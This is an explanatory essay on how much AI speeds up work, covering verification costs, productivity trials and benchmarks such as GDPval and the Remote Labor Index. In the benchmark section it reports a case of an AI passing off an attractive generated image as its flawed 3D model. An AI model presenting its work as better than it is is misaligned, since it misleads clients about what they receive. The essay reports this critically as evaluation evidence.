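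OpenAI's test *GDPval* (2025) compared AI models with human experts on professional tasks, and *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalysed its results for GPT-5. If an expert reviews each draft and redoes the failures from scratch, the work goes 1.12 times as fast as without AI, or 1.39 times if the model gets repeated tries. If failed drafts need almost no repair, the speedup could reach 3.56 times. Even instant and flawless drafts couldn't raise it beyond about 3.7, because reviewing takes 27% of the time the expert would need to do the whole task. OpenAI's announcement mentioned a speedup of 100 times, but that figure counted only the model's time. Models have improved a lot since GPT-5, but the limit will remain about 3.7 until reviewing gets faster.

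A firm can also skip the check and accept the consequences. Let L be the loss from an error that nobody notices. The average cost without checking is c + (1 − p) × L, and dropping the check saves money when:

(1 − p) × (L − w) < v

For the product description, this holds if an unnoticed error costs less than $135. If the share of good drafts rises from 80% to 98%, the limit rises to $810. Better AI therefore gives firms a reason to check less, even when errors would be more serious. For the memo, skipping the check is cheaper than checking if an unnoticed error costs less than $140, but writing the memo by hand is better than either unless that cost is below $116.

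Real checks also miss errors, so the first inequality is too favourable to AI. If the check on product descriptions catches nine errors in ten, using the AI loses money once a missed error costs more than about $1,610. Seeing the AI's answer may also make checkers less accurate, as in the breast-screening experiment.

Firms may skip checking AI output even when errors do a lot of damage, because customers or the public often bear part of the loss. If an error in a product description does $1,000 of damage but costs the seller only $100, the seller has no financial reason to spend more than $100 on preventing it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that this problem will grow. In its model, cheaper computing keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result rises because longer tasks take longer to evaluate and expert checkers are scarce. Firms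 then use unchecked work, and hidden risks build up. The paper suggests that chatbots and image generators succeeded early partly because users can judge their output with almost no effort. Its forecast of rising checking costs is theoretical and would be wrong if AI became good at checking.

### Why one weak task can hold up a job

Most jobs combine several tasks, and doing some of them well may be worth little if the others go badly. The economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, describes such work. As The Scaffold's *the work that remains* explains, the model multiplies the qualities of the parts to get output, rather than adding them. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the examples of a cook who follows most of a recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat.

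Suppose a job has ten tasks and a worker does each at 95% quality. If the qualities multiply, the quality of the whole job is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If AI does nine of the tasks perfectly and the worker does the tenth as before, the quality of the whole rises to 95%. If the employer then gives the tenth task to an AI that does it at 60% quality, the whole falls back to 60%. Automating the first nine tasks also makes the worker's improvement on the tenth more valuable, because each extra percentage point of quality there adds a full point to the whole, up from 0.63 points.

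*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models this effect. In the model, when some of a worker's tasks are automated, the worker spends the freed time on the remaining tasks and does them better. Automating part of a job can therefore raise the worker's pay. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on each other, measures of exposure, which add up the risk to each task separately, overstate how many workers AI will displace. A firm may also do best to automate several tasks together or none at all, so gradual improvement in AI may change employment suddenly.

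How well this describes a job depends on how closely its tasks are linked. A shop assistant who is bad at arranging the window display can still serve customers well. An AI that took over the display would improve the shop without making the assistant's other work more valuable.

Amdahl's law makes a similar point about time. Computer engineers use this formula, named after Gene Amdahl, to calculate how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it. If a share f of a process becomes s times as fast, the new time as a fraction of the old is:

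(1 − f) + f/s

Suppose AI speeds up 30% of a process tenfold. The process then takes 0.7 + 0.03, or 73%, of the original time, a saving of 27%. Even infinitely fast AI would save only 30%. The same tenfold speedup on 60% of the process would save 54%, so after a certain point, applying AI to more of the work helps more than making it faster. The limit of 3.7 in GDPval follows from the same arithmetic, because review doesn't speed up.

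Economists have applied this reasoning to whole economies. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people must still decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will accelerate only once AI has automated the vast majority of such weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find that past automation helped mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. In their preliminary estimates, machines' productivity at a given task grew at least three percentage points a year faster than workers' productivity. This also gives reason to expect large gains eventually, because each task that moves to a machine starts improving at the machine's pace.

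### When automation costs more than it saves

An AI system that does a task as well as a person may still be too expensive. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) made the best-known attempt to measure how often this happens. They identified 420 tasks in the US economy that computer vision (AI that interprets images) could in principle do. For each task, they asked people familiar with it how accurate the work had to be, estimated the five-year cost of a system that accurate, and compared this with the wages it would replace.

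One study of computer vision considered a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. The bakers spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye, so a camera system that did this could save about $14,000 a year. The study estimated that a typical system would cost $1.765 million to develop and $242,840 a year to maintain. The bakery is too small to justify that cost, and so are most firms. Across the economy, only 23% of the wages paid for vision tasks were worth replacing. Even when the study assumed free data, free computing and a small engineering team, the share was only 49%. It rose to 88% if a single system could do the same task for every firm in the country.

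*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a later study by several of the same researchers, models firms that can automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. If each firm builds its own systems, 10.8% of the pay for vision tasks is worth automating, and 8.4 of those 10.8 percentage points come from partial automation. If the firms in an industry share a system, the figure is 96.7%. The two studies model costs and automation differently, so the fall from 23% to 10.8% doesn't mean that automation has become less attractive since 2024. Both find that sharing development costs greatly increases the share worth automating.

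Partial automation does well in this model because the last few points of accuracy are expensive. For a simple yes-or-no judgement, a small system replaces 80% of the labour. A system 20 times as large, trained on four times as much data for five times as many steps, replaces only 91%. A firm may do best to buy the small system and pay someone to do the remaining 20% of the labour.

Since 2024, cheap general-purpose models have changed these calculations most for tasks that need no special training. A business can now send photographs to someone else's model and pay for each use, which is close to the case where all firms share one system. If the bakery sent 200 photographs a day at one cent each, it would pay about $600 a year. It would probably still employ as many bakers, because the time saved is 30% of one person's job, spread over five people who still have to make the bread.

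Lower prices help less when a task depends on knowledge that only the firm has. Svanberg and colleagues describe a manufacturer that wanted to identify its parts from customers' photographs of broken ones. The makers of general models are unlikely to have enough pictures of those parts, so the manufacturer would still have to collect data and pay engineers. AI agents that write software probably make the engineering cheaper too, but somebody still has to connect the system to the firm's stock records and keep it working.

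The researchers expected the speed of automation to depend on the cost components that fall slowest. In their simulation, if the cost of a whole system fell by 50% a year, tasks accounting for half of vision wages would be worth automating by 2026. If it fell by 10% a year, the share would still be below half in 2042. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary by some of the same researchers, therefore predicted an early burst of automation, then a slower phase while firms wait for lower costs or new ways of selling AI. General-purpose models may have shortened that wait considerably for tasks involving text because, as Svanberg and colleagues noted, language skills carry over between settings better than vision does.

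### How several limits could fall together

These obstacles matter less if AI improves in several ways at once. Using AI for the legal memo lost money because half of the drafts were bad and a lawyer had to spend time checking them. Suppose better AI makes 80% of drafts good, and a second AI looks up the cited cases for $3, leaving $10 of checking for the lawyer. The average memo then costs $27 instead of $72. Either change alone would have made the AI worth using, but a firm relying on last year's cost estimates would miss both.

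AI checkers are most useful when their mistakes differ from those of the system they check. Two checkers that each miss 10% of errors, independently of each other, together miss 1%. If they always miss the same errors, the second catches nothing new. Two copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, and so are two models trained on similar material. Checks that don't depend on a model's judgement, such as running a program to see whether it works, avoid this problem.

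Firms can also rearrange the work so that people check it less often. *Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a series of steps and lets AI carry out neighbouring steps as one chain. If a person checks five steps separately at $5 each, the checking costs $25, so the firm saves $17 if AI does all five in a row and the person checks only the final result for $8. The firm may even benefit from giving AI a middle step that a person would do better, because this avoids interrupting the chain. In this model, steady improvements in AI can therefore produce uneven jumps in productivity.

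A new firm can go further because it has no existing jobs to reorganise. The wholesaler with ten invoice clerks had to fit AI around crumpled paper and a weekly payment run. A wholesaler that opened today could accept only suppliers who send orders, delivery notes and bills as structured data, which would leave very little for a clerk to match. It would also avoid retraining and redundancy payments. Established firms that change slowly might still lose their customers to such a competitor.

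Amdahl's law also implies that the biggest gains come last. Speeding up 90% of a process tenfold makes the whole about five times as fast, and extending the speedup to the remaining tenth makes it ten times as fast. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take weak links. Jones's argument would be much weaker if the human tasks that slow a process down were also about to be automated. Progress in 2026 makes that more plausible for research and programming than for work that depends on physical presence or a customer's trust.

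Even liability can shift from the buyer to the vendor. An AI system can't compensate anyone for a mistake, so the buyer usually bears the loss and keeps a person to check the work. But a vendor that is confident in its product can promise to pay for errors, as the maker of the eye-screening system IDx-DR does for clinics. The buyer then has much less reason to pay for a check, and the vendor has a strong reason to know exactly how often its system fails.

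## Experiments on how much AI speeds people up

Experiments can measure whether AI still saves time once people have prompted it, checked its output and corrected its mistakes. Most are randomised controlled trials, which usually compare how long work takes with and without the tool:

change in time = (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI) − 1

A −20% change in time means an hour's job takes 48 minutes, so a person can do 1.25 times as much in a day. At −50%, they can do twice as much. Some experiments count finished pieces of work instead, a measure that is easier for companies to record but also easier to distort.

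### The first results, from before 2025

The best-known early result comes from a test of GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as a programmer typed. Sida Peng and colleagues asked freelance programmers to write the same simple web server, some with Copilot and some without. Those with Copilot took 56% less time, according to Lobentanzer's (2026) review of evidence on AI at work, *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*. The estimate was rough, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of 21% to 89%.

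*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined experiments in which 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company did their ordinary work with or without Copilot. Developers with Copilot completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from 6% to 46%. Lobentanzer cites lower figures for two of the companies: 12.9% to 21.8% more submitted code changes a week at Microsoft, and 7.5% to 8.7% more at Accenture. According to MIT Sloan, the companies designed and ran the experiments themselves. Two of the paper's six authors work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

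The largest early study outside programming followed 5,172 customer-support workers. Their employer gave an AI assistant to some of them before others, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work*. This let the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare workers who had the assistant with similar workers who didn't yet. Those with the assistant resolved about 15% more issues per hour. Most of the gain went to novices and less skilled workers. The most experienced gained little, and the quality of their work sometimes fell.

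These studies tested tools that offered suggestions to a person doing the job, whereas an AI agent in 2026 can take over the job for hours. The studies show that even weak AI helped some people with some work, but they are a poor guide to the size of the effect today.

### METR's first trial

The first experiment to cast serious doubt on these gains came from METR. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) objected that the web server task was unusually basic and that AI models had probably seen it many times in training. They also distrusted counts of finished work, because developers can raise the count by splitting the same work into smaller tasks.

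METR therefore recruited 16 experienced developers to do their normal work for $150 an hour. Each contributed regularly to a large open-source project, whose code anyone can read and help improve. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code. Between February and June 2025, they completed 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, each taking two hours on average.

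The developers described each task in advance and forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI. If they could, they were free to choose any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported how long they worked, including time spent on corrections a reviewer asked for.

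The developers in METR's trial expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%, but it added 19%. Afterwards they still believed that AI had saved them 20%. Experts' forecasts were even further off, although METR offered to pay them for accuracy. The 34 economists predicted a time saving of 39%, and the 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

The developers misjudged how AI would affect their speed, but they were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer. The correlation between their forecast and actual times was about 0.6, whether or not they used AI.

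METR's staff watched the screen recordings and labelled what the developers were doing about every ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent the rest prompting the AI, waiting for it, reading its output and doing nothing visible, which was slightly more common than without AI. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code.

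The researchers considered 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found some support for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it where it didn't help. They also knew their projects extremely well, the projects were large and complicated, and the AI was unreliable and lacked unwritten knowledge about how things were done. Inexperience with the tool is a less convincing explanation, since developers who had used Cursor before slowed down by a similar amount. METR describes this part of its analysis as speculative, because a trial with 16 people can't separate so many causes.

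The size of the slowdown is also uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The 19% figure already includes a correction for the AI tasks being slightly harder. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis, estimates what other researchers might find if they repeated the trial elsewhere. If the effects of AI vary between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials, 95% of the repeats would find that tasks took between 55% less time and 193% more with AI. METR warned readers not to generalise, and thought that AI might well speed people up on small new projects or in code they didn't know. The trial is much better evidence that skilled people can misjudge whether AI is helping them than it is of AI's general effect on speed.

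### Why the follow-up probably came out too low

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, some of them smaller and newer than before. Many had started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, published these estimates:

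| Developers | Work done | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February to June 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Ten who returned | From August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits | From August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero effect. METR also calls the data unreliable because of a severe selection effect. Participants had to do half their tasks without AI, and more and more developers refused. One of the original group wanted to help METR update its findings but felt torn, explaining, "I really like using AI!" METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some developers who would otherwise have accepted the restriction.

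Of the developers who did take part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks that the coin toss had assigned to be done without AI.

In an invented example, a developer has eight tasks that each take two hours by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, and two tasks that each take 20 hours by hand and two with AI. Across all ten, AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 19.2, a saving of 66%. If the developer kept the two long tasks out of the trial, the researchers would measure a saving of 5%.

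METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, and that AI sped up developers more in early 2026 than a year before. But it considers the data very weak evidence of the size of the increase. Besides the missing people and tasks, some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for larger gains within the data. The overall speedup was 6%, compared with 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially and 25% for the developer who seemed to benefit most. These modest gains come from tasks that developers were willing to do by hand, so they can't show how much time AI saved on the tasks that developers held back.

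### Measuring speed when nobody will work without AI

METR has since compared one AI model with another in a November 2026 pilot. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, both Anthropic models released that year. Everyone had the same task of speeding up a script that trains an AI model, and could spend eight hours of their own active time on it. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked roughly 1.8 times as fast.

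That figure doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it. The pilot would give the same result whether Opus 4.6 makes people three times as fast at this task or slows them to nine tenths of their normal speed. Fable 5 would make them about 5.4 times as fast in the first case, but only 1.6 times as fast in the second.

The design avoids the two problems that spoiled the follow-up, since participants don't have to give up AI and can't hold back tasks. It can also show whether newer models help people more, which matters when models change every few months. But the pilot used a single task whose success was easy to measure by the script's running time, and AI is best at work of that kind. METR also counted only the time people spent actively working, so the figure leaves out the cost of computing.

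*We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a way to keep comparing AI-assisted work with unaided work. Researchers would collect tasks, estimate once how long each takes a person without AI, and pay engineers to do them with every new model. Fifty tasks that take an hour each with AI would cost about $10,000 per model. The time without AI would be an estimate, though, and people have been poor at estimating how much time AI saves them.

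Amy Deng of METR tested an even cheaper method in early 2026, using records of work that people had already done. She collected 5,305 transcripts of seven colleagues' sessions with Claude Code from January. An AI model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts by hand. Deng divided this by the time her colleagues had actually spent:

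time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ time spent with AI

The factor ranged from about 1.5 for one colleague to 13 for another. Deng considers these figures a soft upper limit on the true productivity gain, partly because the AI judge's time estimates were usually longer than the 34 human estimates she compared them with. People also use Claude Code mainly where they expect it to help. And someone who is four times as fast during four hours of coding a day, but no faster during four hours of meetings, gets only 2.5 times as much done overall.

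They may also take on work that they would otherwise have skipped. In one sample of eight code changes, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time. Counting all of it as time saved overstates the savings, because the person wouldn't have spent that time without AI.

In the transcripts, the colleague with the factor of 13 kept more than two agents running at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. METR's trials couldn't measure the benefit of running several agents because they gave people one task at a time. It's unclear how valuable the extra work was, however, and seven people at an AI research organisation are hardly typical.

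The research group Epoch AI applied Deng's approach to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On a small but growing share of working days, a contributor produced code that AI judges estimated would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. If those estimates are roughly right, these contributors almost certainly produced much more code on those days than they could have by hand.

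### Doctors and designers

One of the larger trials outside programming tested AI scribes, which listen to a patient's visit and draft the doctor's notes. Microsoft advertised that its scribe, DAX, saved clinicians an average of five minutes per visit. The trial, at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), randomly assigned 238 physicians to use DAX, a competing scribe called Nabla, or neither. Lobentanzer reports that Nabla cut the time doctors spent on notes by 9.5% (confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). DAX cut it by 1.7%, which was too small to distinguish from no effect.

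These averages include visits in which doctors didn't use the scribe. They turned it on in only 30% to 34% of visits, and about 15% of doctors who had a scribe never used it. If Nabla made no difference to visits where it wasn't used, and if doctors used it for fairly typical patients, it cut note-writing time by about 30% when used. That rough estimate is the better measure of the technology's effect, but the 9.5% figure is more useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy Nabla, since its doctors may not use it either.

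Both figures are well below the five minutes Microsoft claimed. In a study of a third scribe, Abridge, 332 physicians spent an average of 5.1 minutes on a note before getting the tool and 4.2 minutes afterwards. Saving five minutes would have made writing a note almost instant. Microsoft's claim could be right only if it included time saved on much more than writing notes, or if its customers had been unusually slow. Another study compared DAX users with similar colleagues and found a saving of about 46 seconds per patient, but the DAX users spent more time on records after hours, so some of the work may have moved to the evening.

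*Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of AI in product design, the work of planning how an app looks and behaves. The participants were 50 designers and 50 product managers, who decide what a product should do but don't usually draw it. Each had to make three changes to a social media app: give it a dark colour scheme, add an item to a menu, and make a panel of comments open at a click. Half could use Figma Make, which produces designs from written requests.

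Participants with Figma Make finished about 20% sooner. Most of the gain went to product managers, who saved time on the simpler tasks. Designers saved time only on the most complex task, and their overall saving was not statistically significant. The researchers work for Figma, which sells the tool, although an outside firm recruited the participants and timed them.

The 20% also covers only people who completed the tasks. If the tool helped some slow participants finish instead of giving up, their times would make it look less useful than it was. It would look more useful than it was if it caused slow participants to give up. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable at the start, but the people who finish in each group may not be.

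### Does AI only feel faster?

Like METR's developers, doctors have misjudged AI's effect on their own speed. Lobentanzer describes a study of 252 physicians, of whom 86.5% thought an AI scribe had reduced the time they spent on documentation. The scribe did help on average. For every additional 10% of visits in which doctors used it, they spent about 30 seconds less on documentation per scheduled hour. But the doctors who thought it had saved them time were no more likely than the others to have saved any.

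People may overestimate how much time AI saves them because they notice effort more easily than time. Some of METR's developers said that working with AI was less tiring, and many kept using Cursor after the trial. Waiting for an answer may not feel like work, and it is easy to forget the time spent fixing a suggestion that looked nearly right. METR found only unclear evidence that developers were trading speed for ease, so this explanation remains a guess. If it is right, the tools have a benefit that measuring time doesn't capture, though employers may not gain from it.

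People can also underestimate how much AI speeds them up. The freelancers who built the web server thought Copilot had made them about 35% more productive, when it had cut their time by 56%. Perhaps they found it hard to imagine how long an unfamiliar job would have taken without help. Because self-reports can err in either direction, they are unreliable, including those in surveys such as METR's, in which the typical technical worker reported substantial gains.

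Lobentanzer's review of these cases concludes that people systematically expect too much of AI before they use it. It gives three main reasons: workers use the tools less than planned, checking takes time, and sellers measure something different from what buyers care about. The last reason is the most convincing because it explains how Microsoft and the UCLA researchers could reach such different figures. The review also sensibly advises companies to write down the benefit they expect, subtract the cost of human oversight, and later measure the result in the same units.

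The review is a much weaker guide to AI in late 2026. Its title refers to agentic systems, but early Copilot only completed code, and two of the review's other examples have even older designs. One is a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from hospital records, and it missed two thirds of septic patients in an outside test. The other is IBM's Watson for Oncology, whose treatment advice matched that of Korean doctors in 48.9% of colon cancer cases, after IBM had advertised agreement of up to 96% for lung cancer. Both are fair examples of disappointing products, but neither resembles an agent that can work on a program for hours.

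The review's main example is METR's first trial. The review's manuscript is dated February 25, 2026, one day after METR published the follow-up, and doesn't mention the newer results. The review attributes the slowdown to the time developers spent reviewing and fixing AI code. METR was more cautious about the cause. It reported that reviewing and cleaning up this code took about 9% of developers' time, and it listed unreliable output as one of five likely causes.

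In the web server trial, the benefit was larger than participants thought, which Lobentanzer acknowledges is an exception to the review's general conclusion. The evidence supports a narrower claim that in several settings up to early 2025, buyers and users expected more than they got. It can't show whether expectations still exceed results, because both expectations and tools have changed since then.

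### Who gains most

In most of the early studies, people who were worse at the task gained more from AI. Inexperienced support workers gained the most from the assistant, which also helped experienced workers more with problems they rarely saw. In the experiments at Microsoft and Accenture, newer developers used Copilot more and gained more from it. AI scribes mainly help doctors who were slow at writing notes. METR's developers, who knew their projects extremely well, slowed down more on the tasks they knew best.

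A simple explanation is that AI supplies general knowledge, which a novice lacks and an expert already has. Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Vibe Coding* that the effect also depends on the code, with AI saving time on new programs but saving less, or even slowing people down, on old and complicated ones. This would reconcile the Copilot results with METR's first trial. However, they point out that no study was designed to test the idea. METR's ten returning developers also now seem to be faster with AI, though that estimate is unreliable.

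The advantage for novices may not last as agents take over more of the work. A novice benefits from each good suggestion when a tool suggests the next line, but an agent returns a finished program that somebody has to check. Lobentanzer argues that a senior developer can spot a flaw quickly, while a junior one may accept it or puzzle over it for an hour. Deng's transcripts also suggest that skill at managing several agents matters a lot. No good trial has yet compared novices and experts using the agents of late 2026.

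### When saved time doesn't become output

METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) distinguishes three ways to measure how much AI helps: on the tasks people did before, on the tasks they do now, and in the value of what they produce. These measures can differ widely because people change what they do when some tasks take less time.

Suppose an analyst has to write four reports a day, which take two hours each without AI and 1.6 hours each with it. With AI, the analyst finishes the reports in 6.4 hours and spends the remaining 1.6 hours making four interactive charts, which take 24 minutes each with AI but would take four hours each by hand. The analyst writes reports 1.25 times as fast as before. The reports and charts together would have taken 24 hours without AI, so by that measure the analyst is three times as fast. But if each chart is worth only a tenth of a report, the value of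 the day's work has risen by 10%.

Figures from AI companies have the same problem. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. He calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents have at least doubled what a researcher gets done. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the assumption about the code is generous.

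Saving one person time can also create more work for someone else. Michels and colleagues cite data from software teams in which the time spent on code review rose by 441%. A trial that measures time only until the author submits the code would miss this increase. METR's first trial included the author's time for corrections, but not the reviewer's time. Stewart and colleagues describe research on Cursor in which developers finished tasks sooner at first, but code quality fell, which slowed later work.

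People may also learn less when they use AI. In a randomised trial that Lobentanzer describes, students who used ChatGPT as a study aid scored 57.5% on a surprise test 45 days later, while those who studied without it scored 68.5%. An employer might accept that loss if AI will always be available, but not if the same people are supposed to check its work.

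## Tests of AI doing paid work alone

Tests of AI working alone give a system the kind of instructions and files a professional would get and require it to deliver finished work, which judges usually compare with a professional's. They measure how often the work is good enough, rather than how much time it saves. In trials of AI assistance, a person corrects the AI's mistakes, so even a mediocre tool may save time. For example, a design that is 90% right may save a designer an afternoon, but a client who paid for a finished design would reject it.

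### Whole freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, data analysis and game development. The projects total over 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours.

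The agent gets the client's brief and files. For one project, the only file is a recorded voiceover, and the brief asks for a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The agent has up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs. In the latest round, a second agent reviewed each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent kept revising until the reviewer approved the work or the budget ran out. Human evaluators then compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a paying client would accept the agent's version. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

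The first results were very low. The best agent, Manus, managed 2.5%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 2.1% and GPT-5 reached 1.7%, as UNU's *Beyond the Hype* reported. In July 2026 the center tested three newer models, and Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the latest standing:

| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
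| Opus 4.6 (leader until July 2026) | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Early reports gave Fable 5 a score of 16.1%. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, explains that this score covered only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test. Even if Fable 5 had failed the other 22, it would still have led with 14.6%.

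Better models account for only part of the rise from 2.5%. The center also gave the newer models stronger software and the reviewing agent, which improved results, and allowed $150 per project for Fable 5 instead of the usual $50. The figures are therefore a poor measure of progress in the models, but a fairer measure of what a customer could get, since a customer would use the better software too.

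Much of the work still looks better than it is. The center published examples of Fable 5's work on three projects and judged that no client would accept any of them as finished. Its engagement ring was far better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture that was supposed to show its 3D model. A client would have to open the 3D file to discover that the model was misshapen and had no surface textures.

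### Office tasks, judged blind

GDPval, OpenAI's test, covers more conventional office work. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. The tasks require documents, spreadsheets, presentations and similar work, and can come with up to 38 reference files, according to the *GDPval* paper. An expert in the field sees the request and two unlabelled results, one from a model and one from a professional, and ranks them. Each comparison ends in a win, a tie or a loss for the model, according to Epoch AI.

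Scores on *GDPval* rose quickly. GPT-4o, released in spring 2024, won or tied 13.7% of its comparisons with professionals, and GPT-5 nearly tripled that about 15 months later, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%. A model as good as the professionals would score a little over 50%, because ties count in its favour. In the graders' opinion, then, GPT-5.2 was probably at least as good as the professionals on these tasks.

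Scores differ widely between kinds of work, which the average doesn't show. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 48% on PowerPoint presentations but only 14% on plain text. Graders also consider style and appearance, so good layout may have helped it. All losses count equally in the score, whether the fault is a clumsy heading or a mistake that would get an accountant sued.

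The newest results come from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and runs its own version of the test. Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866 points, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder at 1,857 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1,856. These are Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. By the usual formula, a model with a ten-point lead wins about 51% of comparisons, so the top three are practically equal. The ratings compare models only with each other, so they can't be converted into the share of tasks a model does as well as a professional.

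### Measuring ability by the length of the task

METR's time horizon rates a system by the length of the tasks it completes, not by comparing two finished products. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR first timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks. It then ran each AI system on the same tasks and fitted a curve to its successes and failures. METR's curve differs from the one in Ord's half-life model. With t for the time a person needs, h for the 50% horizon and b for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, it is:

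chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

When t equals h, the chance is one half. The length at which the system succeeds 80% of the time is:

80% horizon = h × 0.25^(1/b)

If the slope b is small, the 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% one. In February 2026 METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes for 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes for 80%, which implies a b of about 0.53. The model could therefore be described as able to do tasks that take a person nearly two working days or about one hour, depending on the success rate chosen.

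In METR's November 2026 update, the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, had a 50% horizon of about a working week, meaning they succeeded about half the time on tasks that would take a person that long. Their 80% horizon would be about three hours if the ratio between the two horizons were the same as for Opus 4.6, or seven to ten hours if it were the smaller ratio METR found in early 2025. Both figures are rough inferences, but an employer who needs four successes in five should plan around tasks that take hours rather than a week.

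This progress was faster than a well-informed forecaster had expected. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a 20% chance that it would exceed roughly 40 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered her forecasts for software much too conservative.

Model abilities are "getting harder to measure", as the update's title puts it, partly because the tasks have become too easy. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Once a model passes nearly all of them, a few long tasks determine its score. METR later revised Opus 4.6's horizon to about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Longer tasks would narrow that range, but timing several experts on a week-long task is expensive,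 and METR had to estimate how long people would take on most of the tasks in its new set.

The other reason is that much valuable work has no answer that a computer can check. METR added a few such tasks, such as scoring philosophical arguments, at which models did worse than people. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that tasks requiring judgement are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify" (Faisal). METR has too few of these tasks to say yet how fast models are improving at such work.

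The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the recorded times were wrong by as much as people typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

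### Tests of open-ended research

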